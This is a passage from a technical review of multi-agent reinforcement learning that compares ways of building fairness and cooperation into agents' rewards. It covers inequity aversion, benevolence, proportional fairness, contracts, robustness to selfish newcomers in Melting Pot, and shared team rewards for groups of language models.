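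The researchers tested the three repairs only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The agent-specific weights also gave the repaired methods extra settings to tune, which a designer has to choose before training. Normalisation wrongly treats every low range of rewards as natural. If stronger agents always keep one agent away from the apples, its best total so far will be low, so it will look well off whenever it gets a few apples.

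### Estimating rewards that nobody reports

With the third repair, agents still tell one another how much reward they have earned. Mohamed and colleagues point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to do this. In their experiments, each agent receives the others' observations and actions during training, but only its own reward. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the model to the other agents. If eating an apple earns the agent 1, it counts 1 for any other agent that eats an apple. These estimates replace the true rewards in the running totals, and the inequity aversion formula stays the same.

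An agent can recognise only rewards it has experienced. An agent that spends all its time cleaning would gradually forget what an apple is worth, so each agent stores its own rewarded moments and continues to train its model on them.

Running totals are misleading even when the rewards are true. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks much worse off than one that has just eaten, although apples are about to grow. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a look-ahead. When an agent judges how well off another agent is, it includes an estimate of the reward it would receive from now on in that agent's position.

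The table shows the collective return of inequity-averse groups in Clean Up, with 95% confidence intervals over eight runs.

| Agents | True rewards | Estimated rewards and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 820 ± 37 | 664 ± 213 |
| 5 | 964 ± 107 | 1,353 ± 93 |
| 7 | 345 ± 296 | 1,006 ± 133 |

With five agents, the look-ahead seems to explain why groups that estimated rewards did better than groups that knew the true ones. Without it, groups with estimated rewards collected only about half as much, and less than the groups with true rewards. None of the groups in this comparison had both true rewards and the look-ahead. With seven agents, however, groups with estimated rewards did better than those with true rewards even without the look-ahead, collecting 1,069.

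The size of the penalties may also matter, because Mohamed and colleagues tuned it separately for each design. With true rewards, a strong penalty for being ahead made the agents stop eating, so those groups got a weak one.

In Commons Harvest, which has seven agents and a fining beam, inequity aversion with true rewards collapsed to a collective return of −1,935, averaged over eight runs, with a 95% interval of ±4,576. These figures would fit seven runs earning almost nothing and one finishing near −15,500, which takes about 300 fines per episode. So the agents probably stopped harvesting in most runs and kept fining each other in one. Hughes and colleagues had used the same kind of inequity-aversion penalty to make harvests sustainable, but with five agents and a different learning algorithm.

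Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards reached 271 in this game, compared with 211 for selfish learners. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the inequity-averse agents' better result to a weaker penalty for being behind, which gave them little reason to fire. The result is stronger evidence about the effect of the penalty's size than about whether agents need to see one another's rewards.

Benevolent agents, which receive a bonus when the others do well, collected more, reaching 657 with true rewards and 416 with estimated rewards. Estimation was hardest in this game because the large fines dominated what the reward models learned.

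### Workers and beneficiaries

In Clean Up, a group of five benevolent agents that saw one another's true rewards collected 1,530 apples. The poorest agent earned nothing, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing.

Benevolence doesn't discourage agents from splitting into cleaners and eaters. A cleaner's training reward rises when others eat, so it has little incentive to leave the river, and an eater isn't penalized for earning more than the others. The roles also formed early. In the groups where one agent ended up with almost nothing, that agent's return stopped rising within the first two million of five million training steps.

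The group with inequity aversion, estimated rewards and the look-ahead was the more equal one. Its poorest agent earned 252 on average, and its two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. It produced about 12% less than the benevolent group, but the confidence intervals overlap, so equality may not have reduced production. In eight of the nine designs that Mohamed and colleagues compared in detail, the two poorest agents did between 71% and 100% of the cleaning.

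Benevolence with true rewards led to a similar imbalance in Commons Harvest, where one of the seven agents ate about 560 of the group's 657 apples.

In some games, agents must take unequal roles within an episode. In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever at the same moment, for a reward of −1 each, so that the other two can leave through a door, for a reward of 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Mohamed and colleagues' agents learned to reach it without seeing one another's rewards, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode.

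To spread the burden, the researchers gave each agent a record of every agent's estimated returns over many episodes and reduced the training reward of any agent that had been ahead. The agents then shared the lever in all eight runs. The lowest average return among the agents rose from −1 to 1.27, but the group's total fell to about 13.

The total fell because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If they choose independently, exactly three of the five pull with probability

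$$10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18,$$

and this is how often it happened. More accurate records didn't help. The researchers replaced the private estimates with one shared record of true returns, and the total hardly changed.

### Partial views and different values

In those experiments, each agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also tried limiting each agent's view to 15 by 15 squares, and the inequity-averse agents that had shared the work well in Clean Up now earned nothing. Their reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, but their look-ahead had failed.

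| Inequity-averse agents in Clean Up, partial view | Collective return |
|---|---|
| Estimated rewards, with look-ahead | 0 |
| Estimated rewards, without look-ahead | 111 |
| True rewards, with look-ahead | 0 |
| True rewards, without look-ahead | 573 |

To judge another agent's prospects, an agent has to estimate the value of a part of the map that it may never have seen from the other agent's position. Errors in these estimates make an inequity-averse agent react to inequality that doesn't exist. Giving the agents memory brought the return back to only about 400.

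Benevolent agents with estimated rewards still produced about 1,280. The estimates change how strongly each update reinforces an action but leave the training reward unchanged, so an error adds noise to learning without penalising the agent.

Estimated rewards may help with unequal earners. The low earner in the first example gets 0.5 per apple. If it used a model of its own reward to estimate its partner's, it would also credit its partner with 0.5 per apple and see no gap. Its training reward would then be 0.5 instead of −4.5. This works only if the agents differ in what an apple is worth to them. An agent that eats less because it is slower would still fall behind.

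Mohamed and colleagues ran a related test in Clean Up, where two of five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Estimated rewards again led to a more equal division. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent earned 224 under estimated rewards and 117 under true rewards. But all the agents ate about the same number of apples, so the two that valued apples more earned about twice the return of the others. The same happened with true rewards, so the test doesn't show whether agents that could have corrected the difference would be misled by their own values.

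The method also assumes that agents can see one another's observations during training, and rival car manufacturers might refuse to share those too. It can't handle agents that earn rewards from entirely different events, because an agent has no experience of the events that reward the others.

### Other ways to build in fairness

Some researchers have replaced the inequity penalty. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism and fairness in one formula. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, use proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' returns. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, add another learner that offers the agents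 contracts. Only the first paper includes a direct comparison with inequity aversion.

| Method | Compared with | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Inequity aversion | Cleanup, two agents | 0.31 reward per step, against 0.14 |
| Wei and colleagues | Inequity aversion | Harvest, two agents | 0.72 reward per step, against 0.43 |
| Xu and colleagues | Team reward | Clean Up, seven agents | About 120 apples per episode, against 40 |
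| Tłuczek and colleagues | No contracts | Coin Game, two agents | Equality of 0.99, against 0.95, with a similar total |

**Altruism and fairness together.** With two agents, the formula is

$$u = \left(a R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-a) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where the $R$s are the agents' future returns, $a$ is the weight on the agent's own return, and a lower $\rho$ makes inequality more costly. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. The table shows how an agent would value three ways of dividing ten apples.

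| Own apples / partner's apples | $\rho = 1$ (altruism only) | $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 0 / 10 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 5 / 5 | 5 | 5 |

A purely altruistic agent with these weights would give everything away, while the combined formula favours an equal split. The formula also scores an equal split of ten apples higher than an equal split of two, which an inequity penalty does not.

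In Wei and colleagues' harder version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs with their method, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion. In the normal version, both cleaned regularly in six runs with their method and three under inequity aversion. The Harvest result is less certain because it rests on a single random seed. Altruism seems to have mattered more than fairness in that game, since changing $\rho$ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference in groups of five. The agents still need to know one another's true rewards.

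**Proportional fairness.** If $V_j$ is the expected return of agent $j$, each agent $i$ in Xu and colleagues' method maximises

$$\log V_i + w \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j,$$

where $w$ sets how much it cares about the others. Because of the logarithm, one extra apple matters ten times as much for an agent with a return of 10 as for one with a return of 100. The logarithm also suits unequal earners. Tripling what one agent gets per apple adds a constant to its logarithm, which doesn't change which policies are best.

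All returns must be positive for this to work. If we add 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, cooperating with a cooperator is best when

$$w \ge \frac{\log 5 - \log 4}{\log 4 - \log 1} \approx 0.16.$$

Under reward exchange, the corresponding ratio is 1/3, but cooperating with a defector is best only when $w$ is at least 0.76. Between these two values, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does under inequity aversion.

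With Xu and colleagues' method, all seven agents harvested similar amounts in Clean Up, but with the team reward, only two learned to harvest. The comparison may understate how well the team reward works, because training lasted only 300,000 steps, while Guo and colleagues trained their Clean Up agents for 300 million. Xu and colleagues got their best results at $w = 0.7$, not at full altruism, and suggest that agents with some self-interest are more likely to learn to harvest for themselves.

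*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, has a setting that ranges from maximising the total return, through proportional fairness, to raising only the poorest agent's return. It also criticises inequity aversion and the fixes in *Fairness over Equality* because their training rewards depend on history. The same apple can give an agent a different training reward depending on who ate earlier, which breaks an assumption that convergence proofs usually need.

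**Contracts.** Tłuczek and colleagues add a learner, called the principal, that takes all the agents' rewards and pays each agent a share. The share is the same for every agent, but the principal can change it at each step. An agent can reject this contract, and acting costs it a fixed amount. The agents differ in ability, which the principal can't observe. Because it can't check whether pay matches ability, the researchers aim for equal outcomes instead.

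A principal that maximised only its own income paid so little that the total fell to 3.4, compared with 44.6 without a principal. The fair version subtracts a penalty for the variance in wealth among all parties, including the principal. If the principal were excluded, a contract that left every agent with nothing would count as perfectly equal. With the best penalty, the total was 45.5, and equality among the three parties was 0.99.

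The agents didn't necessarily gain from this. The poorest party earned 18.0 without a principal and 14.7 with the fair principal, mainly because three parties now shared the total. The test game was also mild, since taking a coin of the other agent's colour did not reduce that agent's reward. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) warns that an earlier scheme, in which one of the agents proposes the contract, can produce unfair outcomes. A designer could prevent them by limiting how much reward the contract can transfer, but this might lower the group's total.

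## What happens when selfish agents join

The designs described so far assume that one designer trains every agent. Later, somebody may replace one of the agents, or another firm's agent may enter the same environment, and the newcomer may have learned only from its own reward.

In the five-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, each player receives 3 times the fraction of its co-players who cooperate, plus 1 if it defects. Five cooperators earn 3 each. If a selfish newcomer replaces one of them and defects, it earns 4 and the four residents earn 2.25 each. The table shows what happens as selfish agents replace more of the residents.

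| Defectors | Each cooperator | Each defector | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 15 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 5 | – | 1 | 5 |

In every mixed group, a defector earns 1.75 more than a cooperator. If everyone defected, each agent would earn 1. The residents still earn more than that with one or two newcomers, but less with three.

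The residents lose more if they exchange real rewards. Suppose each resident keeps 3/7 of its reward and gives 1/7 to each of the other four players. With five players, 3/7 is the most each can keep while cooperation remains best. If the newcomer takes these shares and gives nothing back, it ends up with $4 + 4 \times 2.25/7 \approx 5.29$, while each resident ends up with $6/7 \times 2.25 \approx 1.93$.

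The exchange also stops giving the residents enough reason to cooperate with each other. Each resident now gives a quarter of its transfers to an agent that sends nothing back, so it bears less of the loss that its defection would cause the others. The largest share of its own reward that a resident can keep and still do best by cooperating falls from 3/7 (about 0.43) to 0.36. Residents that still keep 3/7 and go on learning from their rewards after the exchange would do better by defecting too.

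### One defector in a trained group

For their Schelling diagrams, Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on the team reward with selfish ones. On the open Harvest map, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns by eating the last apple in one patch after another. The cooperators had learned to leave more apples in each patch so that it would regrow quickly, and they tended to hold back even more when a defector was present.

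On the closed map, which has two rooms of apples, only multiple defectors did serious damage. After a lone defector strips one room, it has to find the entrance to the other and travel there, which gives the second room some protection.

A selfish newcomer doesn't always profit from the harm it does. On the open Harvest map, it would earn more by cooperating. It might therefore become more restrained if it kept learning alongside the new group, but an agent with a fixed policy would keep stripping patches. But newcomers have a reason to stay selfish in Clean Up and Coop Mining. In Clean Up, a defector earns more than a cooperator as long as at least three others clean the river. Defectors also profit in Coop Mining, where the cooperators concentrate on gold and leave the iron.

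Inequity-averse agents have a similar weakness. Hughes and colleagues concede that their "guilty" agents are quite exploitable, and their supplement suggests why. If defecting pays $d$ in the short run, cooperating pays $c$, and $x$ of $N$ agents cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group's average by

$$\frac{(d-c)\,x}{N}.$$

Each selfish agent that replaces a cooperator lowers $x$, and so lowers the penalty that discourages the remaining agents from defecting.

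In the five-player game, five guilty agents need a $\beta$ of at least 0.57 for cooperation to be stable. After a selfish newcomer replaces one of them, a resident that defects still gains 1 but gets 1.75 ahead of only three of its four co-players. The condition becomes $1.31\beta \ge 1$, or $\beta \ge 0.76$. Residents with a $\beta$ between these values would start defecting when the newcomer arrived. Those with a higher $\beta$ would go on cooperating, and the newcomer would keep earning 4. Adding a penalty for being behind raises the threshold by $\alpha/3$, because residents who cooperate earn less than the newcomer.

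### Tests with unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a large set of tests of how agents behave with unfamiliar agents. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope with both situations, and with other manufacturers' cars and human drivers.

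A designer may train agents in a Melting Pot game for as long as they like, but never with the strangers that will appear in the test. The strangers are bots that the researchers trained separately, often on special rewards, and sometimes combined with simple scripts such as "clean only if others are cleaning". The agents being tested can't learn during the test. They are scored on their own average return, excluding the strangers' returns.

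There are three main kinds of test:

- In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the strangers.
- In visitor mode, the strangers outnumber them.
- In universalisation mode, copies of a single trained agent fill every place, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, once with individual rewards and once with rewards shared across the group. The table shows average returns on the sixteen-player open Harvest map. The selfish agents that join harvest unsustainably and often fire the time-out beam.

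| Company | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents from the same training group | 16 | 51–66 |
| Two strangers among sixteen | 16 | 16–25 |
| Six strangers among sixteen | 16–17 | 6–13 |

Adding two selfish agents removed most of the benefit of shared rewards, and with six, the agents trained on shared rewards did worse than selfish ones. The selfish agents had little to lose because they were already depleting the apples. For comparison, a group made up only of agents that moved at random earned 30.

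The same thing happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, which has eight players in Melting Pot.

| Company | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents from the same training group | 7 | 19–23 |
| Six agents joined by two defectors | 7 | 6–7 |
| One agent visiting seven unconditional cooperators | 21–31 | 6 |

Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting. During training, these agents met only partners that were learning to cooperate, so they never learned how to respond to defectors. They also earned far less with cooperative strangers than with one another, which exploitation can't explain. This suggests that their behavior worked only with the agents they had trained with.

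Shared rewards didn't always make agents fragile. In Clean Up, when three free-riders joined four agents trained on shared rewards, each of the four earned 4 to 28 on average, compared with 37 to 189 in a group of their own. Selfish agents earned nothing in either case. On the partnership map of Harvest, returns under shared rewards hardly fell when two strangers joined, and didn't fall at all when six did.

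These figures come from a single training run per algorithm and game. *Melting Pot 2.0* used three runs and a larger set of games. Agents trained on shared rewards again did worse overall than selfish ones, but they did best in Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt arenas, and the open and partnership versions of Harvest. *Melting Pot 2.0* concludes that a good agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for others depending on the circumstances.

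The overall ranking also depends on what the tests count as success. In one Clean Up test, three agents join four altruistic bots that do nearly all the cleaning, and the intended solution is to eat apples and let the bots work. In the test with unconditional cooperators, the intended solution is to exploit them. An agent that does not exploit them gets a low score, although a designer might prefer it, especially if the strangers are people. Leibo and colleagues also measured the strangers' own returns, which were higher on average when the strangers played with agents trained on shared rewards.

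The best team in Clean Up averaged 189 per agent, but the average fell to 13.5 under universalisation, in which copies of one member filled all seven places. The team had divided the work between cleaners and eaters, so no single member could do well in a group of its own copies. Such a team is vulnerable whenever a cleaner is replaced, whether or not the new agent is selfish.

### What the contest winners were good at

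In a later contest, 23 teams submitted agents for Melting Pot, and the organisers tested them in 51 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the best entries had won by cooperating well.

The organisers had listed which of 16 social demands each scenario made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept the seven that went with lower scores and didn't duplicate one another. For each entry, they estimated a probability $\theta_j$ of having the ability to meet demand $j$, and a base chance $\rho$ of succeeding where a demand is absent. The predicted score in scenario $i$ is

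$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\bigl[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\bigr],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise. The factors multiply, so strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. The base chance enters once for every absent demand. An entry with $\rho = 0.9$ has a predicted score of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ in a scenario that makes none of the seven demands.

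The highest-scoring entries did well when a scenario required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following a group's conventions. The winning team hard-coded a policy for particular games. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some leading teams, including ones that used learning, may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought little advantage.

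The analysis can't show how well the entries defended themselves against selfish strangers. Every scenario that called for sanctioning also called for teaching, so the model couldn't separate the two. The same was true of ostracism, partner choice and time pressure. Several abilities also mattered in only a few scenarios, which left the estimates imprecise. A high average score in Melting Pot isn't enough to show that a group can withstand selfish newcomers, so an assessor would have to look separately at the resident-mode scenarios with defectors.

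### Punishment and exclusion

In the five-player game, a newcomer gains 1 by defecting, so a fine of slightly more than 1 would make defection unprofitable. In Harvest, a fine takes 50 times as much reward from the target as from the agent that imposes it. At that ratio, a resident would lose only about 0.02 by fining the newcomer. If the newcomer then switched to cooperation, each resident would gain 0.75, so even a selfish resident would benefit from imposing the fine.

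The best evidence is still the Harvest experiment, in which one envious agent among five kept the harvest sustainable, though the agents incurred heavy fines. Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons why fines might fall mainly on defectors. The behaviour that helps an agent avoid an enforcer may itself be cooperative, and enforcers avoid fining one another because the other might retaliate. They also argue that such policing emerges only if agents learn to defect first, as they do in Harvest. Agents trained together on a team reward rarely meet a defector, so they have little opportunity to learn to punish one.

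A fine changes a newcomer's behaviour only if the newcomer is still learning or has already learned to avoid fines. Melting Pot's bots have fixed policies, so fining them would not change what they do. The time-out beam can still help, because it keeps intruders away from the apples. For the open Harvest map, Leibo and colleagues recommend hitting intruders with it whenever they come too close to a patch.

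Exclusion can work well, as it did on the closed map, where selfish agents learned to hold a room and hit anyone who came through the entrance. An agent that controls a room has good reason to harvest it sustainably.

| Company on the closed Harvest map | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents from the same training group | 51–99 | 17–28 |
| Six strangers among sixteen | 37–91 | 8–19 |
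| Twelve strangers among sixteen | 34–81 | 2–5 |

The selfish agents lost relatively little even when strangers outnumbered them three to one. This resembles the territories that formed when Perolat and colleagues gave one agent a beam. It also has the same drawback, which is that an agent without a room gets few apples.

Designers could also include selfish agents in training. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents directly in the test scenarios, but rewarded each one individually. On the open Harvest map, these agents earned only about 16, no more than other selfish agents. The researchers suggest that agents sharing rewards among themselves might do better in these scenarios. Such agents would have a reason to preserve the apples and would also have practice keeping intruders away from them.

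### Conditional cooperation

Residents can also stop cooperating when the newcomer defects. If all four residents in the five-player game do this from the next round on, the newcomer earns 4 in the round it first defects and 1 in each later round. Over two rounds it earns 5 by defecting and 6 by cooperating, so defecting earns more only if the game is about to end.

This response hurts the residents too, because a cooperator's gift is divided equally among everyone else. The residents can't withhold gifts from the newcomer without also withholding them from one another, so their earnings fall from 2.25 to 1. In a two-player game, by contrast, a player can withdraw cooperation from the defector alone.

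*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) shows the two-player version in a small experiment with language models. Each agent chooses a quantity, and raising it reduces the other's profit. When the researchers forced one agent to raise its quantity to 5.625, the other retaliated by choosing 5. When the first agent then cut its quantity to 2.5, the other forgave it and went back to 3.75, all within two rounds. The second agent's restraint faded as the last round approached, when there was no future cooperation left to protect.

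In a harder Melting Pot test, one agent visits seven "grim reciprocators" in the Prisoner's Dilemma arena. These bots cooperate until a partner has defected on them often enough, then defect until the end of the episode.

| Reciprocators stop cooperating after | Selfish visitor | Visitor trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two defections | 33–52 | 8–10 |
| One defection | 24–33 | 8–9 |

When the bots responded one defection sooner, the selfish visitor's return fell by 28% to 37%. The visitor still earned several times the return of 7 that selfish agents earn among themselves, because it had profited from many of the bots by the time all seven stopped cooperating. Once provoked, the bots also defect on every partner, so they soon start punishing one another for what the visitor did.

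Conditional cooperators seem more useful in Clean Up, where they can encourage others to contribute. One bot cleans only while at least one other agent is cleaning. When it replaced one of seven agents trained on shared rewards, the other six had average scores of 125 to 250, compared with 37 to 189 without the bot. Part of this increase occurs because the bot does some of the cleaning but is left out of the average. Selfish agents' scores also rose, from 0 to between 36 and 77, probably because they occasionally cleaned by accident and the bot then joined in.

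A stricter bot helps only when it sees two other agents cleaning. The river usually needs only two cleaners, but if one of the two agents leaves when the bot arrives, the bot leaves too and only one cleaner remains, so the group has to accept a third cleaner it doesn't need. Agents that had learned to keep exactly two cleaners would do badly with this bot, although their policy was efficient among themselves.

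### Withdrawing the sharing

If residents exchange real rewards, they can exclude the newcomer from the exchange and continue to cooperate. In the five-player game, excluding the newcomer raises each resident's final reward from 1.93 to 2.25 and lowers the newcomer's from 5.29 to 4. It also restores the residents' incentive to cooperate. Each resident now divides its transfers among the other three and can again keep up to 3/7 of its reward without gaining from defection.

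Excluding the newcomer from the exchange takes away its subsidy, but defecting still earns it 4, more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. To make defection unprofitable, the residents would also have to fine the newcomer or keep it from benefiting from their cooperation. They can't do the second if the benefit is a clean river that everyone uses.

Experiments on withdrawal have mostly concerned partner choice, not transfers. In one resident-mode test in the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, the six agents could have avoided the two defectors and interacted only with each other. Those trained on shared rewards earned only 6 to 7, so they evidently did not. Avoidance works better when something outside the agents arranges the groups. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) found this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, a study of how copying successful agents affects cooperation.

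### Copying the successful agents

Some training methods regularly replace weak agents with copies of strong ones, and firms may do something similar when they see which products earn the most. If success is measured by an agent's own environment reward, this copying can undo a cooperative design.

Suppose a large population plays the five-player game in randomly formed groups. Cooperators and defectors then meet the same mixture of partners on average, and each defector earns exactly 1 more. Copying makes defectors more common in every generation until no cooperators remain. Cooperators do better only if they meet one another often enough. Let $p_C$ be the average fraction of a cooperator's partners that cooperate, and $p_D$ the same fraction for a defector. Cooperation spreads if

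$$3(p_C - p_D) > 1,$$

so a cooperator's partners must include at least a third more cooperators, as a share of the group, than a defector's do.

Wang and colleagues tested this in Cleanup and Harvest with a population of 50 agents. Each agent learned from its environment reward plus the output of a tiny neural network, which received everyone's recent rewards as input. This reward network could represent guilt, envy or plain altruism. The agents learned their policies within a lifetime, while evolution slowly adjusted the reward networks by copying the more successful ones with small random changes.

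| Reward network | How the groups formed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Nothing in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| One for each agent, selected on that agent's return | At random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No improvement |
| One for each agent, selected on that agent's return | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high returns |
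| One for the whole group, selected on the group's return | At random | About as high as with hand-designed inequity aversion |

When each agent had its own reward network and groups formed at random, the networks evolved to be selfish. Grouping cooperators together fixed this, but only if the agents also had reward networks that could respond to one another's rewards.

Wang and colleagues needed a reliable sign of cooperation to form these groups. In Cleanup, they ranked agents by how much they had cleaned in the last episode. In Harvest, they counted an agent as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, though an agent could also earn less because it was bad at finding apples. The researchers acknowledge that such honest signals are usually unavailable.

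The shared reward network needed no signal, and it learned different rewards for the two games. In Cleanup, agents only had to find others' rewards rewarding. Harvest needed a more complex function, perhaps because agents also had to react to overharvesting. This fits the earlier finding that guilt worked in one game and envy in the other.

But the results with the shared network don't show that cooperative agents can resist selfish ones. All five agents in an episode have the same reward network, so none can have a more selfish training reward than its partners. The researchers also selected the network on the group's total return, which is always higher for a group of cooperators (15 in the five-player game) than for a group of defectors (5). A designer can use this method for its own population, but it doesn't protect that population against an agent from outside.

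Evolution can favour inequity aversion in other games, even when selection acts on individual payoffs. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026), two players bargain over 10 units. Each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. Selfish players care only about their own share. Fair-minded players value an outcome at their own share minus $\alpha$ times the difference between the two shares, whichever player is ahead. Players learn over repeated rounds by choosing the best response to what their partner has done so far. How likely they are to be copied then depends on the units they received, with nothing subtracted for inequality.

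Fair-minded players eventually took over the whole population from any starting share above zero. Torsell attributes this to how quickly different pairs learn to agree and which agreements they reach. The payoffs may explain part of this. When $\alpha = 0.25$ and a partner demands either 7.5 or 5, a selfish player gives in and demands 2.5 once it expects the high demand more than 50% of the time, because a small share is better than none. A fair-minded player dislikes the unequal split, so it gives in only above 71%, which makes it more likely to end up with half.

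This advantage doesn't carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish player can always gain by defecting against a cooperator. In the bargaining game, an equal split is already stable for selfish players, because a player that demands more than half from a partner demanding half gets nothing. The result also depends on how players choose. Torsell describes an earlier model by Kim and Lee that didn't include this kind of learning. In that model, inequity aversion evolved when players knew their partner's type, but not reliably when they were unsure of it.

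Repetition can help cooperators more directly. Suppose two players meet for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each either plays Tit-for-Tat or always defects. Two Tit-for-Tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. In a mixed pair, the defector earns 13 and its partner 9. If $x$ is the fraction of Tit-for-Tat players in the population, they earn more on average when

$$30x + 9(1-x) > 13x + 10(1-x),$$

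which means $x > 1/18$. Above about 6%, copying spreads conditional cooperation, although the defector earns more in every mixed pair. An unconditional cooperator would earn 0 against a defector and give it 40, so it would have no such protection. The calculation leaves out players that copy Tit-for-Tat until the last round and then defect, and these could spread in turn.

A team reward generally produces agents closer to unconditional cooperators, at least when they never meet a defector in training. If successful agents will be copied, the designer therefore has to select whole groups, control which agents meet, or train agents to respond to defection.

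### Repression and reward design

Frank's account of repression explains why changing the training reward protects so little against selfish agents. Fair meiosis restrains even a new selfish variant because the protection comes from the rules that determine who gets what.

Changing the training reward doesn't change the rules of the game, so a defector in the five-player game still gains 1. Du and colleagues write that agents which care about the collective return directly address the core problem of a social dilemma, the opportunity to profit at the group's expense. This is true for agents that learn from such a reward, but any other agent can still profit at the group's expense.

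In the biological models, self-restraint among relatives is the closest counterpart to a changed training reward. Under reward exchange, agents cooperate in this game if they count another's reward at more than a third of their own. Under copying, cooperation spreads if cooperators' partners are more cooperative than defectors' partners by the same threshold of one third. However, a gene that helps relatives leaves more copies of itself because the relatives carry it too, whereas an agent trained to count a stranger's reward gains nothing from that reward when the stranger keeps it.

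Binding transfers come closer to fair meiosis because they change what each agent ends up with. The table compares them with the other arrangements in the five-player game with four cooperating residents.

| Arrangement | Newcomer if it cooperates | Newcomer if it defects | Each resident if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real transfers | 3 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Residents keep 3/7, newcomer keeps everything | 4.71 | 5.29 | 1.93 |
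| All five must share and keep 0.4 | 3 | 2.95 | 2.51 |
| All five must split everything equally | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With binding transfers at 0.4, the newcomer gets slightly less by defecting than by cooperating, so a selfish owner would want its agent to cooperate. But a newcomer that defects still gets more than the residents, 2.95 against 2.51. If the group replaced its lowest-scoring member with a copy of its highest-scoring one, defection would spread even though it lowers the defector's own reward. Only an equal split removes this advantage over the residents, which makes it the arrangement closest to fair meiosis.

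An equal split has its own drawback, since each agent keeps only a fifth of what it earns by its own effort. It also depends on measuring rewards correctly, because an agent that hid some of its apples would gain at the others' expense. The group would have to require every agent that enters to join the exchange, and someone other than the agents would have to count the apples and collect the transfers.

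## Team rewards for groups of language models

When developers train several language models to solve a problem together, the models often have no individual rewards to share or compare. For example, a team solving a maths problem gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every model learns from this team reward, so assigning credit to each model is again difficult.

### One score for a thousand choices

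Many recent methods build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which a single model attempts the same task several times. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to teams and call their method MAGRPO. If the team makes $G$ attempts and attempt $g$ earns $R^{(g)}$, everything that any agent wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage:

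$$A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}.$$

Suppose two agents attempt a problem four times and succeed once. Both agents' text from the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75, and their text from each failed attempt gets −0.25. Training therefore reinforces an agent's text from the successful attempt even if none of it was useful, and discourages a good plan from a failed attempt even if the agent's partner spoiled it. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and neither agent learns anything.

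Learning from a shared reward is harder with text than in an apple game. If two agents each write 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), one late reward has to guide 1,000 choices. Treating a whole reply as a single action shortens the task, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ possible 500-token replies. Liu and colleagues point out that central critics and value decomposition scale badly to so many actions. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) also avoids a central critic, because critics for language models take a lot of compute and are unstable.

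Whole-team rewards were still in use in late 2026. *MAS-OPD* (September 2026) uses MAGRPO as a baseline. One training method in *DecArena* (November 2026) compares eight complete team attempts at each task, so every decision in a poor attempt, including the good ones, gets a negative signal.

### Two models writing one program

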